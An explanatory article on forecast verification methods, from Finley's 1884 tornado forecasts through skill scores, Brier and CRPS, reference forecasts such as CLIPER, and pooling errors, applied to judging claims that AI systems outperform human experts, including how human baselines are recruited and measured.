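# Testing Claims of Superhuman AI Performance with Forecast Verification Methods

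## Accuracy, skill and what a claim to beat experts asserts

Forecast verification measures how good forecasts were by comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists have developed many of its methods since the 1880s, because weather services issue many forecasts, learn the outcomes within days, and are often asked whether they are worth their cost. The same methods apply to a newer kind of claim, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms human experts at some task. Their central rule is that an accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with the figure that a stated alternative, called the reference forecast, would achieve on the same cases.

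### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. He had been studying tornadoes since 1878, according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*. Twice a day he used the latest surface weather map to declare conditions in each district favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours, and he counted these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". In *The Finley Affair* (1996), Allan Murphy pooled three months of the results into one table.

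| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tornado" forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| "No tornado" forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. He published percentages like this without comment. Two months later, in the same journal, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that Finley had committed a "serious fallacy" by treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. Someone who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

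The difference of 44 forecasts comes from the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado, the only ones on which he and the "no tornado" rule disagree. He was right on 28 of those and wrong on 72. Accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal mistakes, so forecasting a tornado raises expected accuracy only when a tornado is more likely than not. That is hardly ever the case in one district over eight hours, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy should almost never forecast such a rare event.

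Skill is the fraction of the rule's mistakes that a forecaster eliminates. The rule makes 51 mistakes. Finley made 95, which is 44 more, so his skill was −44/51, or about −0.86.

Finley's forecasts were still better than chance. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, he would on average have correctly forecast about 1.8 tornadoes instead of 28, and been right about 2,655.6 times in all. He was actually right 2,708 times, so he achieved (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.355 of the possible improvement over random forecasting. Meteorologists call this fraction the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper, though Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had already derived it in 1888.

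The philosopher C. S. Peirce took another route in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a short paper of 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the forecasts and a random one had made the rest, and asked what fraction would reproduce the table. The answer turns out to be the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast) minus the false alarm rate (the share of quiet occasions on which he forecast one):

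28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's results look like those of a forecaster who knew the truth 52% of the time and otherwise predicted a tornado at random on about one occasion in 18. The "no tornado" rule scores zero on both the Heidke and the Peirce score, so Finley ranks above it, the reverse of their order by accuracy.

All of this arithmetic is correct. The −0.86 shows that Finley made more mistakes than he would have by never forecasting a tornado. The positive scores show that tornadoes were more likely when he forecast them, which seems more useful to know for anyone in a tornado's path. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the others.

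The positive scores also have built-in weightings. In the Peirce score, each tornado caught adds 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one catch offsets about 54 false alarms. That ratio comes from how rare tornadoes were that spring, not from a judgment about the harm done by false alarms and missed tornadoes. Doolittle wrote of the score he had derived that "it is not maintained that it has any scientific value". He thought Finley's mistake was to average two unlike classes of forecast, and that correcting for chance only made the mistake harder to see. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen argued in 1893 that no single number could express the worth of a prediction, and preferred to print the table. The table is indeed more useful, because readers can compute every score above from its four counts but can't recover those counts from a single figure such as 96.6%.

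### The skill score

The general form covers both the comparison with "no tornado" and the Heidke score. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists that maintains an online guide to these methods, gives it as:

skill = (score − reference) / (perfect − reference)

"Score" is what the forecasts under test earned on some measure, such as fraction correct or average error. "Reference" is what the chosen alternative earned on the same measure and cases. "Perfect" is what a flawless forecaster would earn, which is 1 for fraction correct and 0 for any measure of error. The denominator is the room for improvement over the reference, and the numerator is how much of that improvement the forecasts achieved. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 equals the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. For error measures, where lower is better,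 both differences change sign, so the formula still works and simplifies to 1 − score/reference.

Accuracy and skill can rank forecasters in opposite orders. The working group's guide has a made-up year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It rained on 105 days, so always forecasting "no rain" would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. The forecaster was right on 44 more days than that rule, which was wrong on 105, so the skill is 44/105, or 0.42. Finley's forecasts were over 13 percentage points more accurate but had negative skill by the same test, because the event he was forecasting almost never happened.

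The difficulty of the cases also affects accuracy in ordinary weather. Stanski, Wilson and Burrows observed in *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (1989) that Canadian precipitation forecasts were usually more accurate in winter than in summer. Summer rain varies over short distances and is harder to place, so the lower accuracy was presumably not due to a loss of skill among the forecasters.

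The same survey lists the three usual reference forecasts by how much a person must know to make them. Chance requires no knowledge. Persistence, which predicts that the latest observed state will continue, requires only the current weather. Climatology, which uses the historical frequency of the outcome for that place and season, requires the historical record. None of them requires any knowledge of meteorology, and a comparison with experts replaces them with a much stronger reference.

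### Scores for probabilities

Finley had only "yes" and "no" at his disposal. A forecaster who can say "28%" needs a different kind of score, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem at the US Weather Bureau. Verification had been a matter of controversy for over half a century, he wrote, in large part because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score that now bears his name is the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes:

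Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for three days, and it rains only on the first. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is their mean, 0.047. A climatological forecast of 0.3 every day would score (0.49 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3, or 0.223. The forecaster's skill against climatology is therefore 1 − 0.047/0.223, or about 0.79.

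Rare events can make forecasts look good on the Brier score, just as they can on accuracy. Giving tornadoes a probability of zero on all of Finley's occasions scores 0.018, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge. Finley's own forecasts, read as 100% and 0%, score 0.034. If he had said "28%" instead of "tornado" and "0.9%" instead of "no tornado", his score would have fallen to 0.015, against 0.018 for a constant forecast of the average frequency, and his skill would have been +0.14. The improvement comes only from no longer claiming certainty, since his reading of the weather maps is unchanged. The new score is somewhat too favorable, because the two percentages come from the same three months they are tested on.

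For a quantity such as temperature, the forecast may be a whole distribution of possible values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends Brier's idea to that case:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to a value of x or below, y is the observed value, and the term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 once x reaches y and 0 before that. For each threshold x, then, the formula takes the squared error of one probability forecast ("will it be x or lower?"), and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. The result has the units of the quantity, and lower is better. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for machine learning weather models, uses an equivalent form that is easier to work out by hand:

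CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over these draws. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the true value. The second term offsets this by half the average distance between two draws, so that the score does not penalize an uncertain forecaster for reporting that uncertainty.

Suppose a forecast gives equal probability to two temperatures, 18°C and 22°C, and the actual temperature is 24°C. The forecast's average distance from the truth is (6 + 2)/2 = 4°C. Two random draws from the forecast are the same half the time and 4°C apart the other half, so they differ by 2°C on average. The CRPS is the average distance from the truth minus half this average difference, or 4 − 1 = 3°C. A single forecast of 20°C has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 4°C. If the actual temperature had been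 20°C, the single forecast would have scored 0°C and the two-temperature forecast 1°C.

When a forecast contains only a few values, the CRPS calculation understates the spread of the distribution behind them, partly because it pairs each value with itself. The "fair" CRPS leaves out these self-pairings, which lowers the score in the example from 3 to 2. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair CRPS because it compares forecast products that contain different numbers of values.

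Both the Brier score and the CRPS are proper scoring rules: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

### Three senses of a good forecast

Everything so far concerns the match between forecasts and events. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) called this match "quality" and distinguished it from two other things people mean by "good", consistency and value. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they say. A forecaster is inconsistent if they privately think rain has a 40% chance but announce 70% to be on the safe side. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

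Forecasts fairly often have high quality but little value, or the reverse. The Joint Working Group's example of the first is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Its example of the second is a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. Most standard scores would penalize that forecast heavily, yet a human forecaster could make good use of it in writing a public warning. Consistency is harder to study. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, said they could not assess it because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments, which they thought was typical.

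Forecast quality has several parts, and two of them, calibration and discrimination, recur in comparisons of people with machines. Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities or values and what then happens on average. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Finley's calibration was poor, since he predicted tornadoes roughly twice as often as they occurred, according to CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, an Australian teaching page on the case. His discrimination was much better. He forecast "tornado" on 55% of the occasions that had tornadoes and under 3% of those that did not. Anyone with a record of past errors can repair poor calibration, for example by replacing "tornado" with "28%", but this relabelling cannot supply missing discrimination.

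A claim that AI outperforms experts is usually a claim about quality, and often about one part of it.

### How weather forecasters work with models

Weather supplies many of the best-documented comparisons, and they make little sense without some idea of how a modern forecast comes about.

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and solves the equations of atmospheric motion on it, moving forward a few minutes of simulated time at each step. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs a well-known one. Developers of new models very often choose its single high-resolution forecast, called HRES, as the benchmark they try to beat.

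Any such model needs a starting state. Instruments cover the globe unevenly, so weather centres blend observations with a short forecast from the previous model run to produce a gridded estimate called an analysis. They also produce reanalyses, which cover past decades using more data and one fixed version of the model. Most AI developers use ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis.

Developers train a machine learning weather model on decades of reanalysis, adjusting its parameters until it can take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict the state some hours later with small errors. It does this without solving the equations of motion. For longer forecasts, the model uses its own output as the next input. Training takes a lot of computing, but a trained model can produce a ten-day forecast in minutes on a single chip, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer. Most machine learning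 models still depend on physics-based models, which helped produce the reanalysis they learned from and, in most cases, the analysis that starts each forecast.

Small errors in a weather model's starting state grow with time. Weather centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states and call the set of forecasts an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs give rain, the raw probability of rain is 30%. If the runs stay close together for a week, the weather is probably in a predictable phase. Some machine learning models also produce ensembles, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a standard score for both kinds of ensemble.

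Finally, post-processing uses a model's past errors to correct its raw output statistically. If a model's forecasts have been two degrees too cold at one airport on clear nights, the correction adds two degrees to its forecast for the next clear night there. American forecasters have long used a version called Model Output Statistics (MOS). A comparison with a raw model can give quite different results from a comparison with the same model after correction, and only the corrected model resembles what a weather service would use.

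### The parts of the claim

In 1891 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton, whose paper Murphy summarizes, wrote that any description of forecasting success had to allow for chance and include the kind of phenomenon, its time, duration, intensity and importance to the community, and how far ahead the forecast was made. For people who forecast only occasionally, Clayton also wanted to know whether they had chosen periods of settled weather, when forecasting is easy.

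The claim "AI outperforms experts" needs a list of the same kind. Brooks and Doswell's comparison of forecasts of the daily high temperature at Oklahoma City is a completed example, although in their data the experts did better than the machine.

| Part of the claim | What it has to specify | Oklahoma City, 1993–1994 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version, its tools and any correction of its output | The average of two MOS forecasts |
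| Experts | Who they were and how they worked | Forecasters at one National Weather Service office |
| Cases | Which ones, and how they were picked | 590 days with every forecast available, 12 to 24 hours ahead |
| Score | The measure on which one side wins | Mean absolute error |
| Information | What each side could see, and when | Models run at 00 UTC; people forecasting at about 08 to 09 UTC |
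| Margin | The size of the difference | 2.80°F for the experts, 3.04°F for the system |

A change in almost any row changes the result. For example, the experts' lead depends on which system they are compared with. Their error was 16% to 17% lower than that of either MOS forecast alone, but only 8% lower than that of a simple average of the two. It was 58% lower than that of persistence, which had an average error of 6.62°F. The same forecasters, on the same days, therefore had a skill of 0.58, about 0.17 or 0.08, depending on the comparison, and a press release could have quoted any of these figures.

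The choice of score can change which forecast wins. Mean error, or bias, is a standard score that averages errors with their signs, so warm and cold mistakes cancel. On this score, the experts were 0.49°F too warm and the combined MOS forecast was 0.22°F too cold, while persistence, easily the worst forecast by every other measure, was off by only 0.15°F. Bias alone is a poor basis for choosing a forecaster. A count of large mistakes favors the experts more strongly than the average size of the errors does. The experts missed by more than 10°F on 8 days, compared with 12 for the combined forecast.

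This comparison is least even in the information each side had. The human forecasters issued their forecasts eight or nine hours after the starting time of the model runs, and they could consult MOS guidance. The data support the conclusion that experts with access to the machine's output and later observations did slightly better than the machine, but they don't show how experts would do without that output. Many claims about AI rest on comparisons with the opposite imbalance, in which the system can search, retry or consult material that its human rivals did not have.

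Brooks and Doswell doubted that a few degrees matter to many users in most cases, and they left open the value of the 0.24°F improvement. They named exceptions, including power companies, which can save tens of thousands of dollars when the temperature forecasts they use to predict demand improve slightly.

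## Choosing the reference forecast

The same Oklahoma City forecasts had a skill of 0.58, about 0.17 or 0.08, depending on the reference. Anyone who claims skill therefore needs to justify their choice of reference, and meteorologists have a rule for making that choice.

A naive forecast is one that people can make without understanding the weather. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reported general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. Beating a less accurate one doesn't show skill if a better forecast requires no understanding either. Murphy complained that verifiers accepted this rule but didn't follow it. They usually chose climatology or persistence, although meteorologists had shown some 30 years earlier that a mixture of the two is more accurate than either.

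### Mixing climatology and persistence

Suppose the average temperature at a station for this time of year is 20°C, and today it is 26°C. For tomorrow, climatology gives 20°C and persistence gives 26°C. Warm spells tend to last but also to fade, so a forecast between the two seems sensible. Where it should fall depends on the lag correlation r, the correlation between the temperature on one day and the temperature on the day being forecast. Today's departure from average carries over in full if r is 1 and carries no information about tomorrow if r is 0.

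Let s² be the variance of temperature around its average. Climatology always forecasts a departure of zero, so its error is the departure itself and its mean squared error is s². The error of persistence is the difference between two departures, each with variance s² and with correlation r between them, which gives

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2(1 − r)s²

A mixture forecasts a fraction w of today's departure. Its mean squared error is (1 − 2wr + w²)s², which reaches its minimum of (1 − r²)s² when w equals r. When r is 0.5, the best mixture keeps half of today's six-degree departure and forecasts 23°C.

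| Lag correlation r | Climatology | Persistence | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 s² | 1.60 s² | 0.96 s² |
| 0.5 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² | 0.75 s² |
| 0.8 | 1.00 s² | 0.40 s² | 0.36 s² |

Persistence is the better of the two simple references when r is above 0.5, and climatology is better when r is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two have equal error, and the combination improves on them the most. A forecaster with an error of 0.75s² at that point has zero skill against the combination, which uses only a temperature reading, a table of averages and the value of r. The same forecaster has 25% skill against both climatology and persistence, and this agreement makes the result look solid.

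Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, analysed the error of persistence in a simple model where each day's departure from the average is a fixed fraction r of the previous day's plus a random shock. If s² is the variance of the departures, the mean squared error of persistence is the sum of a systematic part, (1 − r)²s², and a random part, (1 − r²)s². The systematic part comes from forecasting that a warm spell will continue at full strength when on average it weakens. Multiplying the forecast departure by r shrinks the forecast toward the average and removes the systematic part, so the combination's error is only the random part.

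Correlation also falls as forecasts reach further ahead. If it is 0.8 from one day to the next in the toy atmosphere, it is 0.64 over two days, 0.51 over three and 0.41 over four. Persistence is therefore harder to beat than climatology for the first three days, and climatology is harder to beat from the fourth. If a graph shows skill over ten days against only one of them, the comparison is hard at one end of the graph and easy at the other.

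The World Meteorological Organization's rules for checking seasonal forecasts, the *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, are similar. Climatology is the standard reference. Ordinary persistence is "never recommended" for scores based on squared error because it is so easy to beat. The optional second reference is "damped" persistence, which is another name for the combination of persistence and climatology. According to the document, unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the weather need a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcomes before they show any skill against climatology. The persistence formula gives the same threshold. With a correlation of 0.4, such forecasts have a mean squared error of 1.2s² and a skill of −0.2, but shrinking them to 40% of their size reduces the error to 0.84s² and raises the skill to +0.16.

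The averages and the correlation have to come from data outside the test. With ten years of seasonal forecasts, for example, a verifier can forecast each year from the average of the other nine. Climatology's mean squared error is then 23% higher than if each year were forecast from the average of all ten. Including the test data in the average makes the reference forecast look too accurate, which understates the forecaster's skill.

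### How the National Hurricane Center defines skill

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) measures its track forecasts against a more elaborate combination called CLIPER, short for "climatology and persistence". DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2022), in *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite*, list its inputs: the storm's latitude and longitude, its maximum wind, the recent changes in its position and wind, and the date. A regression fitted to past storms uses these inputs to predict the storm's future positions. The inputs don't describe the surrounding atmosphere, so the forecast is the same whether or not an area of high pressure is about to block the storm's path.

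CLIPER began in 1972 as a forecasting tool. According to Aberson's *What are those track and intensity models*, numerical models had trouble beating it until the 1980s. When better models arrived, forecasters relied on it less but kept it as a benchmark. The NHC now treats CLIPER's error as the "no-skill" level and uses it as the reference in the usual skill formula.

Franklin's *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification* gives an average official track error of 154.2 nautical miles three days ahead for Atlantic storms in 2003–2007, against 301.0 for CLIPER, a skill of 49%. At 12 hours the errors were 34.0 and 46.6 nautical miles, a skill of 27%. Skill was higher at three days, even though the error was over four times as large, because a storm's present motion is a good guide to the next 12 hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives track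 skill of 52% to 72% for the 2025 Atlantic season.

The same season shows how a reference forecast adjusts for difficulty. For storm intensity, the NHC uses a similar climatology-and-persistence model that also accounts for storms weakening over land. The storms that season were unusually hard to forecast, and this model's errors were up to 90% above their five-year averages. Official intensity errors were 40% to 50% above their own five-year averages from 60 hours onward, but skill relative to the reference stayed near its record high.

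Some critics have argued that CLIPER is a poor measure of difficulty and that an average of several weather models would be a better baseline, particularly for judging human forecasters. Cangialosi and colleagues reply with an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. Their defence is therefore much weaker at long range, and they concede that CLIPER is probably less useful for a single storm. The reply also doesn't resolve the objection about judging human forecasters, because a forecaster who copied the model average every time would show high skill against CLIPER. Measuring what forecasters add to the models requires using the models as the reference.

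Even "CLIPER" can mean two reference forecasts of different strength. After each season, NHC analysts reconstruct every storm's "best track" from all the available data. CLIPER has substantially lower errors when it starts from these tracks than when it starts from the estimates forecasters had at the time. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the version based on those estimates fairer for judging real-time forecasts, though long historical comparisons generally have to use the best-track version. Longer forecasts required a new model, because only about 27% of the Atlantic storm positions on record still had a cyclone to track seven days later, too few for the old regression. DeMaria and colleagues describe a successor that steps a storm forward hour by hour.

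The idea has also been applied beyond hurricanes. In *Application of the El Niño-Southern Oscillation CLImatology and PERsistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, Knaff and Landsea built a version for El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, and redefined skill as the ability to beat it, "a more difficult task" than beating persistence. They found that persistence explains at most 17% of the variance in Pacific sea surface temperature three seasons ahead, while their model, which combines climatology and persistence, explains up to 41%. A new model that explained 40% would therefore far outperform persistence but fall slightly short of the combined model.

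### False skill from pooling

A verifier can also end up with a weak reference by accident, by pooling cases that have different climatologies. Imagine two towns. It rains on 90% of days in one and on 10% of days in the other, and a forecaster who knows only this gives a 0.9 probability of rain every day in the first and 0.1 in the second. In the wet town the expected Brier score is

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

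and by symmetry it is also 0.09 in the dry town. Now the verifier puts all the days together, finds that it rained on half of them, and uses 0.5 as the climatological forecast. That scores 0.25. The forecaster's apparent skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64, without a single look at the sky.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated a planet with two small islands and completely unpredictable weather. The forecasts for each island were random draws from its own climate, and the event was a temperature above zero. The three standard scores they tried should all have been zero, but they rose as the islands' average temperatures moved apart, because the pooled calculation counted the difference between the islands' climates as forecast skill.

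Pooling also hides differences between forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster lowers the Brier score to 0.072 in each of the two towns. The second forecaster's skill is 0.20 against the local climatologies, and the first's is 0. Against the pooled rate, the second's skill is 0.71 and the first's is 0.64, which most readers would take for a near tie.

Unequal weighting causes a second distortion. In another of Hamill and Juras's simulations, forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other, with equitable threat scores of about 0 and 0.53. This score is the number of hits beyond those expected by chance, divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms minus the hits expected by chance. The pooled score was 0.50, well above the midpoint, because the event was much more common on the second island, which accounted for 98% of the hits.

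The effect is large in real data too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day across the contiguous United States. A single table for the whole country gave an equitable threat score of 0.415. When they grouped locations by how often such days occur and averaged the groups' scores, the result fell to about 0.28. The forecasts were best in wet regions, which had dominated the national table.

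Hamill and Juras suggest two remedies. Verifiers can calculate skill separately for groups of cases with similar event rates, then average the results if they need one number. Or they can redefine the event so that its rate is the same everywhere, for example as a temperature in the top tenth for that place and season. The first remedy needs enough cases in each group, and the second may change the question someone wanted answered. In every case, Hamill and Juras also advise scoring the climatological forecasts first to check that their skill is zero, which takes little work.

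*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) repeats the warning for comparisons between machine learning and physics-based weather models. The warning should also apply outside weather. For example, in a set of yes-or-no questions about world events, some kinds of question nearly always resolve "no". A forecaster who knows only which kinds these are will show skill against the overall rate.

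### A ladder of references

The references so far form the lower part of a ladder. Higher up are forecasts that do require meteorology.

| Reference | What it takes to produce | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | At most the overall frequency of the event | The forecasts have some connection with the outcomes |
| Climatology | A historical record for the place and season | They contain information about the particular day |
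| Persistence | The latest observation | They anticipate some of the changes |
| Combination, such as CLIPER | Both of these, and the relationship between them | They contain information beyond the record and the latest observations |
| Previous operational system | The forecasts that a weather service already produces | The new system improves on the old one's raw output |
| Post-processed system | The same forecasts and a record of their past errors | The improvement is more than that statistical correction could supply |

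This order can vary. Climatology and persistence swap ranks as r passes 0.5, and a well-corrected old model can beat a newer uncorrected one. The fifth reference is the natural choice when deciding whether to replace a system. When the NHC retired a simple track model in 2017, DeMaria and colleagues compared its successor with the retired model and found that the successor's errors were 10% to 15% lower.

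Human experts vary in how well they forecast relative to other references, and so do the market prices that can serve as a reference for forecasts of world events. Scoring the experts against less demanding references, such as climatology, on the same cases is therefore worthwhile, because a system that beats the experts has not achieved much if they do worse than climatology.

### The same models against two references

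Machine learning weather models illustrate how much the choice of the strongest reference forecast can matter. Developers usually compare them with the raw output of physics-based models, as Gneiting and colleagues observe, but weather services correct that output statistically before publishing it.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two machine learning ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast (which they call WeatherGen), on temperatures two metres above land in 2022. Their main reference was the raw ECMWF ensemble, but they also included a version corrected with a widely used form of post-processing that adjusts the ensemble's average and spread. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25% better than the raw ensemble's, compared with 17% for GenCast and 14% for the post-processed ensemble.

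If the raw ensemble's CRPS is set at 100, WeatherNext 2 scores 75, GenCast 83 and the post-processed ensemble 86. These figures are enough to justify changing the reference forecast.

| System | CRPS, raw ensemble = 100 | Skill against the raw ensemble | Skill against the post-processed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 75 | 25% | 1 − 75/86 = 13% |
| GenCast | 83 | 17% | 1 − 83/86 = 3.5% |

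WeatherNext 2 keeps about half of its lead and GenCast about a fifth. The published percentages are rounded, and taking the least and most favorable ends of their 90% intervals gives a range of roughly 12% to 14% for WeatherNext 2 and 2% to 6% for GenCast. Subtracting one skill score from another would have given 11% and 3%, which is close here but wrong in general. The correct conversion is

new skill = (system's skill − new reference's skill) / (1 − new reference's skill)

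with all the skills on the right measured against the old reference. It works for any error score with a perfect value of zero, as long as each percentage compares average scores over the same cases. It can fail for an average of skill scores from separate places.

Changing the reference doesn't change the ranking of the systems here, and it can't on any single set of cases, because every system's score is divided by the same number. It does change the size of each system's lead over the reference, and whether there is a lead at all. The reason in this example is fairly clear. The raw ensemble's runs stay too close together, with only 65% to 70% of the spread they should have at short range and about 88% at five days. Part of the machine learning models' advantage comes from more accurate uncertainty estimates, and post-processing can give a physics-based model much of the same improvement.

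The corrected ensemble is the better reference for a claim about what weather services could already issue, which is why Wessel and colleagues included it. But it favors the physics-based side, because they corrected only those forecasts, and Gneiting and colleagues note that machine learning models might also gain from post-processing. The 3.5% is an average over all temperatures, and GenCast's lead is clearer on heat extremes.

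### When a weak reference is the right one

The NHC needs a fixed reference to tell whether its forecasts are better now than in 1990. Weather models keep improving, so skill measured against each year's best model could stay flat for decades even if forecast errors halved. CLIPER requires only positions, winds and dates, so analysts can apply it to old storms as easily as to new ones, which Franklin counts as one of its main attractions.

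A weak reference is also suitable for testing whether anything can be predicted at all. A forecast of next season's rainfall that beats climatology even slightly could give a farmer new information, and there may be no stronger reference to use. In its rules, the World Meteorological Organization advises against using even damped persistence as the reference for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, because year-to-year variations there change so much in character from one season to the next.

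The choice of reference also depends on what people would otherwise use. Post-processing needs a record of past forecasts and observations. A weather service without one might be choosing between the raw ensemble and GenCast, and for its forecasters the 17% is the relevant figure. But a result against a weak reference doesn't support a stronger claim, such as that GenCast's temperature forecasts are 17% better than those a well-equipped weather service can issue.

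### Why a perfect score may be out of reach

Skill is a forecast's improvement over the reference, as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a perfect forecast as one that names the outcome exactly, which is often impossible. If rain tomorrow has a 30% chance given everything that anyone could measure today, the best possible forecast is 0.3. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, while a perfect forecast would score zero.

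In the toy atmosphere of Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, random shocks keep every forecaster's mean squared error at or above (1 − r²)s². At r = 0.5 this minimum is 0.75s², so the highest possible skill against climatology is 25%. The forecaster in the earlier example, who was no better than a free combination, would also be the best possible forecaster in that atmosphere. Real forecasters can do better because maps of pressure and wind contain information that yesterday's temperature at one station does not. Their error presumably still has a minimum, but its value is uncertain.

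Errors in the data treated as truth further raise the lowest error a forecaster can expect. The NHC's average track error is above zero even at the hour when the forecast starts. This is partly because the best track, which forecasts are scored against, deliberately smooths out short wobbles. It may put a hurricane's centre five to ten miles or more from where the eye actually was, so even a forecaster who placed the eye exactly would show an error.

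A skill of 0.6 might therefore be 60% of the possible improvement over the reference, or nearly all of it. An estimate of the best attainable score could replace the perfect score in the formula, but such estimates come from models of predictability, and a better forecasting system can prove them wrong. It seems safer to publish the raw scores of both the system and the reference, so readers can recalculate the skill when the estimate changes.

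## Measuring the human experts

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as the AI, under stated conditions. Unlike climatology and CLIPER, which are calculated from archived data that others can use to check them, a human baseline requires an experiment. Whoever runs it decides who takes part, how long they get, what they may look up and how to reduce their results to one number. Any of these decisions can change the baseline by more than the lead an AI developer wants to claim.

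### Who takes the test

SuperGLUE is a set of ten English language-understanding tasks from 2019. By 2023 seven AI systems ranked above the human entry on its leaderboard, and claims of superhuman ability followed. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the human scores came from crowdworkers. One reading task used 2,257 of them, paid an average of $3.60 an hour. For six other tasks the organisers paid $23.75 an hour and admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in a short training round. In chess, by contrast, IBM had tested its Deep Blue computer against Garry Kasparov.

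The people also answered fewer questions than the machines. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task, they answered 100 questions, about 3% of the full set, and scored 89.0%. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. An accuracy of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, so chance in which questions the people were given could account for much of the 3.4-point gap.

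Some recent benchmarks recruit experts more carefully. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of protein design, hired 11 researchers with a doctorate or at least five years of equivalent experience, and checked their résumés and publications. Seven had hands-on experience with the kind of software the test involved.

Credentials show that someone has been trained, but not how well they do a particular job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found a large gap even among professional programmers. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it gave real problems from one of its own code repositories to outside contractors, who were competent but had never seen the code. One fix took a maintainer of the code 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed minor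 changes before the maintainers could accept it. On the four problems with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

Maintainers and contractors are both experts in some sense. A company that wants to replace its maintainers needs the 5-minute figure, while one that would otherwise hire a contractor needs the 81-minute figure. The best evidence of expertise is a track record on similar cases. Weather forecasters have one, and superforecasters need one to qualify.

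### Time, pay and tools

METR's main human data come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, while METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460.

Under the pay scheme, people could earn more by abandoning a hard task early and starting another, and some apparently did. METR usually describes an AI agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's researchers calculated the same figure for the people and got about 1.5 hours, although they had paid for up to eight hours of work per task. They consider this result artificially low.

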